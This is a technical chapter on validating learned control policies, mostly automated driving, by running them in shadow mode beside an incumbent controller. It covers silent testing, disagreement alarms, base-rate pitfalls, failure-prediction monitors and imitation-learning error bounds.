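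Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have worked on this problem under the name *Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation* (VAAFO), because proving safety by ordinary test driving is enormously expensive. In *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, Wachenfeld (2017) treats accidents as rare random events. Showing, with a 5% chance of error, that a car averages at least D kilometres between accidents requires a test of 3D kilometres without an accident, or about 4.7D with one. If D were 100 million, an accident-free test would take 300 million kilometres. Wachenfeld concludes that nobody can afford such a proof before the cars are in mass use, and discusses VAAFO as a way to collect data for safety assessment.

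Customers' cars cover such distances anyway, but a kilometre in shadow mode provides weaker evidence than a kilometre under the policy's control. Wachenfeld points out that when a test driver intervenes to avert danger, someone must work out afterwards how severe the accident would have been. In shadow mode, every accident the policy might have caused is hypothetical, so its severity must be worked out in the same way.

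Wang (2021) developed VAAFO into a working system in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*. Its virtual car runs in shadow mode while a human or an earlier automated system drives the real one.

To correct the positions of surrounding objects, Wang uses a coordinate transformation. On a flat road, the calculation has two stages. The computer first converts an object's position relative to the real car into a position on the map, and then works out where that point lies relative to the virtual car:

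p_v = R(−θ_v) × (x_r + R(θ_r) p_r − x_v).

Here p_r and p_v are the object's positions relative to the real and virtual cars, x_r and x_v are the cars' positions on the map, θ_r and θ_v are their headings, and R rotates a position through the given angle. Relative speeds need a similar correction. If both cars point straight along the road, the rotations drop out and the formula adds the nine-metre gap to the pedestrian's 40-metre distance.

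This transformation works for a list of detected objects. A policy that reads camera images directly would need new images rendered from the virtual car's viewpoint, which is much harder. The transformation also cannot supply anything the real sensors missed. For example, the virtual car might change lane and have a clear view past a lorry that still blocks the real car's cameras.

Another difficulty is that other people react only to the real car. A car might be following 20 metres behind it at the same speed. When the virtual car brakes, the driver behind has no reason to slow down, because the real car has not slowed. After about 4.5 seconds, the following car passes through the virtual one, and the log records a rear-end collision that the driver would probably have avoided.

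Wang limits how far the virtual cars separate from the real car with two settings. The *lifetime* is how long a virtual car runs before the system discards it, and the *birth cycle* is how often the system starts a new one from the real car's current state. For instance, with a lifetime of five seconds and a birth cycle of one second, five virtual cars would be running at once, each with a different amount of accumulated separation.

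A short lifetime keeps the virtual car's surroundings believable but hides slow failures. If a policy lets the car drift sideways at 10 centimetres a second, starting 90 centimetres from the edge of the lane, the car will cross the edge after nine seconds. But a virtual car with a five-second lifetime drifts only half a metre before a new one replaces it, starting from the real driver's position, usually near the middle of the lane. The log may therefore show several small corrections that the policy failed to make, but no departure from the lane.

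VAAFO lies between an open-loop and a closed-loop test. In the short time the virtual car exists, it reaches some of the states that the policy's own actions lead to, and its early mistakes affect its later decisions. However, its actions don't affect the traffic around it.

Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, address the surrounding traffic more directly. They start a simulation from the real scene, estimate what the surrounding drivers intend to do, and simulate how those drivers would react to the tested function. They then search the result for errors and collect statistics on the distance driven safely. The driver behind can brake, but the outcome depends on how well the simulated drivers resemble real ones. Simulated drivers who always brake in time would hide the danger of a policy that stops too suddenly.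 BMW took part in related work on passive virtual endurance testing, König's doctoral thesis *Absicherung hochautomatisierten Fahrens durch passiven virtuellen Dauerlauftest*.

The same correction is simpler for the hotel's cooling valves. Suppose that, every five minutes, a room's new temperature is 0.9 times the old one, minus 0.01 degrees for each percentage point of valve opening, plus the effects of sun, guests and everything else. An imaginary room under the policy's control would have the same sun and guests. When we subtract one room's equation from the other's, those effects cancel:

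new gap = 0.9 × old gap − 0.01 × (policy's valve position − incumbent's).

The computer adds this gap to the measured temperature to get the temperature of the imaginary room. If the policy always opens the valve 15 points wider than the incumbent, the imaginary room is 0.15 degrees cooler after one cycle and about 1.1 degrees cooler after an hour. Errors in the model grow with the gap. If the model overstates the valve's effect by 30%, the temperature is wrong by about 0.05 degrees after one cycle and about 0.3 after an hour, so the imaginary room should also be used only for a limited time. Guests can also react to the real room, for example by opening a window when it is too warm, and the calculation would then wrongly include an open window in the imaginary room.

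### Triggers based on danger, and what the tests found

Engineers can use a virtual car to record scenes in which the policy would have led to a dangerous situation, even if its action differed little from the driver's at the start. Wang's triggers use a *criticality index*, which measures how close a situation is to an accident.

Time to collision is a simple measure of this kind. If a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 10 metres per second, it has two seconds left. The research page *Verification and validation*, which presents later work on silent testing, criticises existing measures because they either work only after the event or consider only movement along the road. It proposes a measure based on acceleration that considers several evasive manoeuvres. In the example, stopping before the obstacle requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. Moving two metres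 sideways in the two seconds available requires an average of only 1 metre per second squared, not counting the acceleration needed to straighten up. If the next lane is free, the situation is less critical than the braking figure suggests.

Recording the index for the real car as well makes a trigger easier to interpret. A high value for both cars suggests that the scene was difficult. If only the virtual car has a high value, either the policy made a mistake or the surrounding traffic did not react to a car that was not there. Engineers can identify many of the cases where traffic did not react by checking whether the danger came from behind.

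Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, demonstrated the method on two simulated cases and one from real traffic, and the triggers found critical scenes. Three cases are enough to show that the system can run during a drive and that its triggers work, but too few to estimate what share of a policy's dangerous decisions it would catch.

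Later tests explored ways to increase that share. In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Wang, Storms and colleagues staged scenes in which pedestrians crossed a road under different levels of danger. They ran several virtual cars with different starting states, which exposed unsafe situations they had not anticipated, especially ones prone to false detections of objects. A plausible reason is that a falsely detected object beside the real car's path does not affect that car but may be in front of a virtual car that starts slightly to one side. One real drive can therefore test several nearby situations, though only within the area that the real sensors cover.

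The same work applied silent testing to a program that detects lane markings, using images altered to mislead it, and the chosen measures identified the difficult cases. The test compared only perception, as in Karpathy's talk, so the problem of a virtual car drifting away from the real one did not arise.

Wang's thesis also used simulations and road tests to work out where VAAFO applies, and placed it among other safety validation methods. That role is sensible given the limits described above, since testing a scene that depends on a long chain of the policy's own decisions, or on other drivers' responses to them, requires a simulation or a controlled trial.

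### Faults that look like disagreement or agreement

When the incumbent is a computer program, engineers can find many recording faults before they test the learned policy. They run a second copy of the incumbent in shadow mode and compare its actions with the original's. If the program has no randomness, the actions should match, and any difference points to delays, missing inputs or mismatched units. The test will not reveal faults that appear only when the two controllers' actions differ.

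Unequal delays in the two records can look like disagreement. If a driver turns the steering wheel at 20 degrees per second and the log pairs the driver's angle with a proposal from a tenth of a second earlier, two identical steering patterns will differ by two degrees. The difference is largest when the action changes quickly and disappears when it is steady. Engineers can test for this by shifting one record in time and checking whether the disagreement falls sharply at the same shift throughout the log. When both controllers are programs, engineers should pair actions that came from the same input and report the computing delay separately, since a policy that is too slow has a real fault. People are harder to align because their reaction time varies with the situation.

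Many policies use their previous action as an input or keep an internal memory. In shadow mode, engineers must choose which previous action to supply. Suppose the policy proposed opening a cooling valve to 55%, but the incumbent kept it at 40%. If the policy receives 55% as its last action, the room will seem to respond too weakly to cooling, and the policy may open the valve further. If it receives 40%, its inputs are consistent, but it is continuing a sequence of actions chosen by the incumbent. Running one copy of the policy with each version shows how much the choice matters. If the internal memory is faulty, disagreement tends to grow with the time since the last reset and drop when someone clears the memory.

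Integral windup in a PI loop can take hours to become obvious. Suppose the incumbent holds a room at 22.5 °C while the shadow controller aims for 22 °C and adds two percentage points of valve opening per degree of error in each five-minute cycle. This integral term alone raises the shadow controller's proposal by one point per cycle, from 40% to 100% in five hours. In the log, the disagreement climbs steadily while the error keeps the same sign, then stays high for some time after the error reverses. If engineers reset the integral sum in each cycle so that the shadow controller starts from the valve's real position, the two controllers always agree at the start of the cycle, and only the next proposed change is worth comparing.

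**Information that only the human has.** An operator may reduce a flow because a colleague has telephoned to say that a pump is about to stop. Such disagreements often cluster around particular people, shifts or places, and the operator takes different actions in states that look identical in the log. Sometimes the reason appears in the sensor data a few seconds after the human has acted. Extending each recording past the trigger helps to identify these cases, as does asking the operator for a brief explanation on the same day. (Deciding whether the human's action was better is a separate matter, which comes later under adjudication.)

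**Copying the incumbent's last action.** The *copycat problem* arises when a policy trained to imitate someone learns to repeat that person's previous action. It creates false agreement, whereas the faults so far mostly create false disagreement. False agreement is more dangerous in a warning system because nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while its computer logs ten decisions a second. The driver's action is "stay" 299 times and then "go" once. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action matches 299 of the 300 decisions, or 99.7%. If the policy controlled the car, it would repeat its own last action instead and never start moving.

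*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) suggests that the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. Removing the previous action from the inputs may not be enough, since two successive camera images can reveal whether the car was braking. More information can therefore make a policy worse. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* that policies trained on a history of observations sometimes perform worse than those trained on the latest observation alone.

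Shadow mode is particularly bad at exposing a copycat, a policy that repeats the incumbent's recent actions, because every new input contains evidence of what the incumbent has just done. A copycat changes its action just after the incumbent does and never before. A fixed hardware delay can produce a similar pattern, but engineers can distinguish the two by replaying the log with twice the interval between inputs, which doubles the copycat's lag and leaves the hardware delay unchanged.

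Engineers can also compare the policy with a trivial rule that repeats the incumbent's last action. If the rule agrees with the incumbent as often as the policy does, the policy's overall agreement is no evidence of skill. A better score would count only the moments when the incumbent starts to brake, turn or move a valve, and credit the policy for changes it proposes in time. In the traffic-light example, the repeating rule's score would fall from 99.7% to zero.

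Several remedies act during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one by Bansal and colleagues, who hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network had to use other cues. *Fighting Copycat Agents* instead penalises a policy for retaining information about the previous action. Chuang and colleagues redesigned the network and report better results than earlier remedies in a driving simulator and a simulator of moving bodies such as robots. Replaying the shadow log with the past positions hidden is a useful check on any of these policies. If agreement drops sharply, the policy may have been following the incumbent, although a policy that needs past positions to estimate speed would also get worse.

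## Turning two streams of actions into an alarm

A good log records an action from each controller at every moment, and an alarm must reduce these to a yes or a no. Engineers must choose how to measure the distance between the actions, over what period to measure it, how much timing difference to allow between the controllers, and what distance should trigger the alarm. The same recording can produce many alarms or none, depending on these choices.

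### Distance between actions

The simplest measure of the distance between two actions is their difference divided by the actuator's range. If the hotel's loop sets a valve to 40% and the learned policy proposes 55%, the distance is 0.15. A machine with several actuators has one distance for each, and taking the largest keeps a big difference in one actuator from being hidden in an average. The calculation uses only the log, and an engineer can check any value by hand.

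The same distance between two actions can have very different effects, though. In a simple model of a car, the sideways acceleration is v² × θ / L, where v is the speed, θ the angle of the front wheels in radians and L the distance between the axles. If L is 2.8 metres and the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of the steering wheel, a one-degree difference at the steering wheel changes the sideways acceleration by 0.01 metres per second squared at 5 metres per second, and by 0.37 at 30. Converting each action into the acceleration it would cause makes the differences comparable across speeds, but it requires a model of the machine.

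### Distance between planned paths

Many driving policies propose a path instead of a steering angle. Engineers can then average the distance between matching points on two paths, for example the planned positions at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. A twitch of the wheel barely changes this average, while a small steady difference adds up. (Open-loop tests often use the same number as a score, and how well that score predicts good driving is a matter for the next section.)

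A human incumbent doesn't provide a plan, so engineers have to use the path the person went on to drive. A three-second comparison is therefore ready three seconds late, which is good enough for reviewing recordings but not for a live warning.

Path distance also mixes differences in position with differences in timing. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, separated the two for VAD, a neural network that plans a car's path, by comparing its plans with recorded human driving. Three seconds ahead, the plan was more than a metre too far forward or back in 79.2% of frames, and more than a metre to one side in 31.5%. A speed difference of 1.2 kilometres an hour produces a one-metre gap in three seconds. An alarm based on total distance would therefore often go off only because the policy drives a little faster or slower than the person did.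 Separate thresholds for the two directions reduce this problem, but the forward threshold cannot be very large when there is a stopped lorry ahead.

### How improbable the incumbent's action is

Both distances become unreliable when a policy has several good options. Suppose a tyre lies in the middle of a lane and a car can pass it on either side. The learned policy steers 5 degrees left or 5 degrees right with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 1 degree around each angle. The driver steers 5 degrees right.

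If the log contains one action sampled from the policy, the distance is near zero half the time and near 10 degrees the other half, even though neither the policy nor the scene has changed. Logging the policy's average action is worse, because the average is straight ahead and the distance would be zero for a driver who hit the tyre.

A better measure for this case is how improbable the incumbent's action is under the learned policy:

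surprise = −ln π(b | s),

where π(b | s) is the probability density that the policy assigns to the incumbent's action b in state s. A low density gives a high surprise.

| Driver's steering | Distance from the policy's average | Distance from one sampled action | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° right | 5° | about 0° or about 10° | 1.6 |
| 5° left | 5° | about 0° or about 10° | 1.6 |
| straight at the tyre | 0° | about 5° | 13.4 |

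This measure requires engineers to calculate the policy's probability density, which is hard for some policies even when drawing actions from them is easy. For those policies, engineers can draw twenty actions and measure the distance from the incumbent's action to the nearest one. If the policy is equally likely to choose either of two options, the chance that all twenty draws miss the one the incumbent chose is about one in a million. Drawing many more actions makes the test lenient, because one of them will eventually fall close to almost any action.

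Surprise also depends on how widely the policy spreads its probability. If the standard deviation is 10 degrees, the policy's most likely angle has a surprise of 3.2 and an angle 5 degrees away has a surprise of 3.3. Almost no reasonable action would set off the alarm, even though such a wide spread may be a sign of trouble. A harmless one-degree difference produces a surprise of about 49 if the standard deviation is a tenth of a degree. Engineers should therefore log the spread as a separate signal.

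Even a well-calibrated density shows only whether the policy might have done what the incumbent did. If the policy assigned half its probability to passing on the right and half to hitting the tyre, the driver's right turn would still have a surprise of 1.6. Detecting the bad option requires checking the policy's samples, for example by testing whether each planned path is clear.

### How long to measure

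A single reading can be wrong because of sensor noise or a missed camera frame, so alarms usually combine readings over a window. If the noise in 30 readings is independent, averaging shrinks it by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Readings taken a thirtieth of a second apart tend to share much of their noise, so averaging them reduces it by less.

Averaging delays the alarm. Suppose an alarm averages the steering difference over one second and has a threshold of 3 degrees. A sudden, lasting difference of 12 degrees crosses it after a quarter of a second. A difference of 4 degrees takes three quarters of a second, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels more than 22 metres. One remedy is to run two windows at once, a short one with a high threshold for sudden differences and a long one with a low threshold for slow drift.

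In practice, an alarm can come too late. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) describes a system in which a software copilot helps a human driver when a risk score crosses a threshold. The system failed in 7% of simulated runs and 13% of real ones. The main cause in simulation was that the score crossed the threshold too late on abrupt and sharp turns, when the copilot could no longer recover the vehicle within its planning horizon. In the real runs, measurement noise and a joystick that updated only ten times a second added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of lag.

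### The same action, slightly earlier or later

Suppose the learned policy and the driver both brake at 3 metres per second squared for a red light, but the policy starts 0.4 seconds sooner. For those 0.4 seconds, the distance between their actions is as large as if the policy had braked for no reason.

Engineers face a similar problem when they check whether a finished control program behaves like the mathematical model it is based on. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) uses two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Every value in one signal must have a counterpart in the other within ε of it and no more than τ earlier or later. With τ set to half a second, the two braking records match.

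This rule ignores the order of events. If one controller swerves left and then right within half a second, and the other swerves right and then left, every left has a nearby left and every right a nearby right. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use a measure that preserves order. It allows any retiming r that stretches or squeezes one signal without reversing it, and takes

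distance = the smallest value, over all such r, of max(largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(t) − y(r(t))|).

The first term is the largest shift in time and the second is the largest remaining difference in value. Retiming cannot turn a left-then-right swerve into a right-then-left one, so the two remain far apart. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) therefore classes this measure as the stronger of the two. Since one term is in seconds and the other in degrees, engineers have to decide how many degrees should count as much as one second. Deshmukh and colleagues also proved that if one signal satisfies a timing requirement, a nearby signal satisfies a slightly relaxed version of it. Their algorithm processes the data in a moving window, so it can run while the signals arrive.

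A tolerance for late actions delays the alarm. When the policy brakes and the incumbent does not, the computer must wait τ for a matching action before it can raise the alarm. The tolerance should also reflect the harm a delay would do. A five-minute delay may be acceptable for a hotel valve, but a car at 20 metres per second that brakes half a second late travels another 10 metres. For braking, it makes sense to let the policy act early by more than it may act late.

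Too little tolerance can be dangerous if the alarm disconnects a controller. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 shut down almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. According to the investigators' findings, as reported by Aviation Safety Network, each computer compares the rudder commands from its two channels, and the channels were running unusually far out of step. When the pilot pressed the pedals at touchdown, just as the computers were switching to the control rules for the ground, the difference between the commands crossed the monitoring threshold. The first computer shut down and control passed to the second, then the third, but both had the same timing problem. The aircraft lost its thrust reversers, ground spoilers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

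### Arguing Machines

*Arguing Machines*, which Fridman and colleagues first posted in 2017, is an early example of a complete disagreement alarm on real driving data. They began by testing the idea on two image-recognition networks. The main network mislabeled 25.2% of the pictures, and the two networks disagreed on 23.3%. If a person settled every disagreement correctly, the error rate would fall to 10.7%, the share of pictures to which both networks gave the same wrong label. Sending that person the same number of randomly chosen pictures would lower the error rate only to 19.3%, so disagreement was a much better guide to what needed checking.

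For the driving test, the team used 420 hours of recordings from cars driven by Tesla's Autopilot. They trained a neural network to predict Autopilot's steering angle from camera images. Because most driving is straight, they selected about 100,000 training frames so that small angles would not dominate. The best of five input formats showed the network how the image had changed over the previous second.

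In this experiment, Autopilot was the incumbent and the network ran alongside it, but the researchers wanted the alarm to show when Autopilot was in difficulty. A disagreement between two controllers could equally come from trouble in either one. The network had also learned from Autopilot, so it probably copied some of Autopilot's regular mistakes.

The alarm used a simple calculation:

1. Limit both steering angles to between −10 and 10 degrees, and divide by 10.
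2. Add up the differences between them over one second, or 30 frames.
3. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 10.

A total of 10 over 30 frames means an average difference of 3.3 degrees. A sudden, steady difference of 6 degrees crosses the threshold in a little over half a second, and a steady difference of 3 degrees never does. The limit in step 1 hides some differences in sharp bends. If one controller steers at 12 degrees and the other at 40, both count as 10 and the difference is zero. An oscillating difference may also cancel out, unless the program drops the signs before adding.

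The recordings contained 6,500 disengagements, some started by the driver and some by Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues defined a disengagement period from five seconds before each one to one second after it. They drew one-second test windows evenly from these periods and from other driving. At a threshold of 10, the mean of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate was 0.096. Subtracting this from 1 gives the study's well-known figure of 90.4%.

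The paper describes the 90.4% figure in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the system predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging and in need of supervision. According to the body, the system can tell from any one second of driving, with 90.4% accuracy, whether a disengagement will follow within five seconds. The abstract's version leaves out false alarms. The body's version is closer to the calculation, but "any one second" is too broad because half of the test windows came from disengagement periods, a far larger share than in ordinary driving.

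The last second of each disengagement period is also a problem, because the driver has already taken over. A label in the paper's picture of the test car describes the recorded steering as coming from "Autopilot or Human", so a window from that second compares the network with a person who may be turning off the road. The difference is then a result of the takeover and cannot have warned of it. An alarm five seconds before a takeover also counts the same in the single accuracy figure as one a tenth of a second before.

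A disengagement is not necessarily a failure, either. Fridman and colleagues treated all 6,500 as situations that a human handled better, but 6,500 in 420 hours is about one every four minutes, which suggests that many were routine. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) used a larger collection from 99 car models and found that 60% of 16,446 takeovers were for turns, lane changes, or stops at lights and signs. Even careful reviewers have trouble deciding why a driver took over; when team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, only 79.4% of the labels matched. Drivers also miss problems, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) attributes both false positives and false negatives in disengagement records to imperfect human supervision.

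Fridman and colleagues also installed the system in a Tesla, where it warned the driver on a screen within 200 milliseconds of receiving an image. They reported that it appeared to work reliably during a demonstration in evening rush-hour traffic. This suggests the calculation is fast enough, but a demonstration cannot provide an error rate.

### What 90.4% means in ordinary driving

If the 6,500 six-second periods do not overlap and all fall within the 420 hours, they take up 10.8 hours, or 2.6% of the driving. The published figure is an average of two error rates, so calculating the alarm's precision requires assuming a value for each. Suppose the alarm goes off in 90.4% of windows in disengagement periods (its sensitivity) and does not go off in 90.4% of the others (its specificity).

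An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows. About 93 belong to disengagement periods, and the alarm catches 84 of them. It also goes off in 9.6% of the other 3,507, or roughly 340. About one alarm in five is therefore right. Dividing the same average error differently changes the result, but false alarms remain the majority:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct windows per hour | False windows per hour | Precision |
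|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.4% | 90.4% | 84 | 337 | 20% |
| 95.0% | 85.8% | 88 | 498 | 15% |
| 85.8% | 95.0% | 80 | 175 | 31% |

Neighbouring windows often belong to the same event, so a driver would hear fewer separate warnings. If falsely flagged windows came in runs of ten, the driver would still hear about 34 false warnings an hour, or about one every two minutes. An alarm that never went off would classify 97.4% of windows correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare.

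Precision falls further as the system improves. If a better Autopilot disengaged only once in ten hours and the alarm kept the same error rates, about one alarm in 640 would be correct. To make half the alarms correct at the original disengagement rate, an engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 9.6% to 2.4% without losing sensitivity.

The threshold is usually easier to set by starting with how many false alarms people will accept. One false window an hour means a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%. Testing that requires continuous recordings of ordinary driving, not a balanced set of clips. Wang and Zhou note that their own selected clips can show what is associated with takeovers but not how many false alarms a driver would get per hour. By the rule that Wachenfeld used for accidents, three hours without a false alarm would be enough to show that the rate is below one an hour.

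A gate that takes control away from the policy needs a stricter threshold than a trigger that only saves a clip.

### Different thresholds for different manoeuvres

A single threshold also fails because the controllers differ more in some manoeuvres than others. Suppose harmless steering differences have a standard deviation of 1 degree on straight roads and 5 degrees in turns, and the car spends a tenth of its time turning. A threshold of 3.3 degrees would then flag about 0.1% of harmless moments on straight roads and 51% in turns, so about 98% of the false alarms would come from turns. For a 1% false alarm rate in each case, the thresholds would need to be 2.6 degrees on straight roads and 12.9 degrees in turns.

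In their audit, Advani and colleagues found that this effect can make a poor monitor look good. They scored monitors by AUROC, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. The curve plots the share of bad cases that a monitor catches against the share of good cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area is a ranking score like the one Jadhav and colleagues used for robot arms. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC always compares one bad case with one good one, it does not depend on how rare bad cases are and does not measure precision.

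In one test, a case was bad if the direction of VAD's planned path in its final second differed by more than 10 degrees from the direction the human drove. A monitor that received only the navigation command, such as an instruction to turn left, reached an AUROC of 0.795 without any information about the road, the traffic or the planned path.

The command worked because large heading differences are rare on straight roads and common in turns. For example, suppose 20% of frames are in turns, and the heading differs too much in 30% of those frames but in only 2% of straight ones. A monitor that scores every turn frame 1 and every straight frame 0 has an AUROC of 0.82, even though it does not separate good turns from bad ones. Within sharp curves, where most heading failures occurred, all of Advani and colleagues' monitors were close to chance.

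Sideways differences followed a similar pattern. VAD's plan was more than a metre to one side of the human's in 24.7% of cases on nearly straight paths, compared with 52.5% on sharply curved ones. The best monitor of these differences had an AUROC of 0.909 overall but only about 0.70 on the sharp curves. Evaluations of a disagreement alarm should therefore include results for each manoeuvre as well as the total.

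When each manoeuvre has its own alarm threshold, it is safer to base that threshold on how much acceptable controllers differ, such as several good drivers on the same bend, and to report the learned policy's average disagreement with the incumbent in each manoeuvre separately. If engineers instead base the threshold on the policy's usual disagreement, a policy that handles every turn badly will have a high threshold in turns and raise few alarms there.

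### Monitors that need no second controller

Running a second controller takes computing power and maintenance, and some monitors do without one. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) recorded where a driving network's predictions differed from human drivers' actions, then trained a monitor to predict the size of that difference from the scene. The monitor needed human actions only for training, so it could run in a car with no human driver for comparison. The approach depends on failures clustering in recognisable situations, such as busy junctions or bad weather.

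In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) predicted disengagements directly. Using three months of data from BMW's research vehicles, they trained a network on sequences from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The network's only inputs were the car's own state data and the number of objects the car had detected, and it predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. A related study, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used the car's sequence of planned paths, with more than 2,600 disengagements from six months of test drives. It improved on earlier methods that used simple inputs by more than 3% in a comparison of ROC curves.

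The group later averaged the predictions of two networks in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022). One used camera images to recognise difficult places several seconds ahead, and the other used state data to detect sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. The averaged prediction was more than 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate of 20%.

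These results have the same base-rate problem as *Arguing Machines*. The test data covered 14 hours, and TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* (2021) gives around 2,500 driver interventions. If the 14 hours were continuous driving, drivers would have intervened every 20 seconds. The numbers would fit 2,500 ten-second clips from before interventions and about as many from normal driving, totaling just under 14 hours. At one prediction a second, a 20% false-positive rate in continuous driving would mean about 720 false alarms an hour. This does not show that the method is worse than *Arguing Machines*, because the cars, disengagements and warning times all differed, and a prediction seven seconds ahead is much harder than one that may come at the last moment.

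Monitors trained on past disengagements can only detect the kinds of trouble drivers have already met, whereas a second controller may respond correctly to something new. Engineers can test whether the second controller adds useful information. Advani and colleagues recommend first building a strong monitor from whatever is easily available, then checking whether an additional signal improves it on the same cases.

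They applied this test to VAD's internal activations. A monitor that used only the activations had an AUROC of 0.868 for predicting when the planned path would average more than two metres from the human's. A monitor that used the car's state, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the activations did not improve it. That score is partly circular, because the planned path helps define the error. When the monitors instead had to predict which plans would pass within a metre of another road user, the score of the monitor without activations fell to 0.703, and the activations did no better.

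Wang and Zhou ran a similar test on a form of disagreement. They fitted a formula for human braking to 822 cases in which a driver had taken over and kept following the same car. For the period before takeovers, when the assistance system was in control, they used the formula to calculate what a human driver would have done over one second from the same starting point. They compared the two outcomes by *looming*, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car 20 metres behind another and approaching it at 4 metres per second has a looming of 0.2 per second. Only looming above the formula's result counted as disagreement, so the measure ignored cases in which the system was more cautious than a person.

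In Wang and Zhou's data on 1,887 approaches, which included 308 disengagements, each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second. But adding the disagreement to a model that already had the speed, closing speed and current looming raised its AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.765. They found that a flexible model of the car's recent motion could capture much of the same information without the human formula.

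## Whether disagreement on logged data predicts failure in operation

An alarm uses disagreement at a single moment, but engineers deciding whether to release a learned policy usually look at its average disagreement over a whole log. They hope that a policy that stays close to the incumbent in the log will also work when it has control. Theory offers limited support for this, and in experiments, how well average disagreement predicts failure depends heavily on which policies the researchers compare.

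### How small errors grow

Suppose engineers train a policy on recordings of careful drivers, who nearly always stay within 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane. Once in control, the policy steers slightly too far left, and the car ends up 30 centimetres from the middle. The camera now shows the road from a position rare in the recordings, so the next steering angle is likely to be worse. That takes the car to 50 centimetres, where the policy has no examples. Engineers call this growth of mistakes *compounding error*. It doesn't happen in shadow mode, because the driver keeps the car near the middle.

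Ross and Bagnell put a limit on it in 2010. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the share of logged states in which the policy's action differs from the incumbent's. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the result is

J(π) ≤ J(b) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. Here ε is exactly the kind of disagreement rate that shadow mode measures.

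*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) briefly explains why the extra cost can grow with the square of the run's length. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it incurs the full cost in each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001, the expected extra cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. Doubling the run's length roughly doubles both the chance of a mistake and the average number of steps it affects.

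Since the total cost can't exceed T, the bound adds no information once T reaches 1/ε. A car that makes ten decisions a second and disagrees with its driver in one state in a thousand reaches that point in 100 seconds.

Some problems do show the full quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues get a better one by measuring ε on the policy's own states:

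J(π) ≤ J(b) + uTε,

where u is the most that one different action can add to the total cost if the incumbent takes over straight afterwards. (The proof uses the same cancellation as the performance difference lemma.) If the incumbent can recover from any single mistake at a cost of 5, then 100 steps with ε = 0.001 add at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the first bound. If nobody can recover from a mistake, u is about as large as T and the improvement disappears.

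Shadow mode doesn't measure disagreement in the states the learned policy would reach if it were in control. DAgger, a training method from Ross and colleagues, lets the policy act, records the states it reaches, and then collects the expert's action for each one, which is hard when the expert is a person.

### When actions are continuous

Both bounds count exact mismatches, which suits a choice between "stay" and "go". But they would also count a valve position of 40.3% instead of 40% as a mismatch. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come very close to an expert's continuous actions and still almost never match them exactly. The disagreement rate is then close to 100% and the bounds are uninformative, so engineers have to use the size of the difference instead.

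It might seem that small differences are harmless in a stable plant, where disturbances die away by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they need not be. They construct a family of problems in which the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. From n recordings, a learner can match the expert on the expert's states with an error of order εₙ. Yet for any learning method that returns a policy of a simple type, some problem in the family makes the error in operation at least

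C × min(1.05^T × εₙ, a fixed ceiling),

where C is a constant. The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 steps. It is roughly 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

An example with a one-dimensional state x shows the idea behind the proof. An action u moves the state from x to 0.5x + u in plant A and to 0.5x − u in plant B. With no action, both plants halve any disturbance at each step. The expert for plant A uses u = −0.8x and the expert for plant B uses u = +0.8x, so each brings its own plant to −0.3x. But the expert for A would take plant B to 1.3x, and a disturbance of 0.01 would grow to 1.9 in twenty steps. If the log contains only moments when x is zero, both experts choose zero every time, so they agree perfectly and the log can't be used to tell which one is safe.

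In this toy case, a cautious learner could simply do nothing. The full construction rules this out, because doing nothing there would imitate the expert badly.

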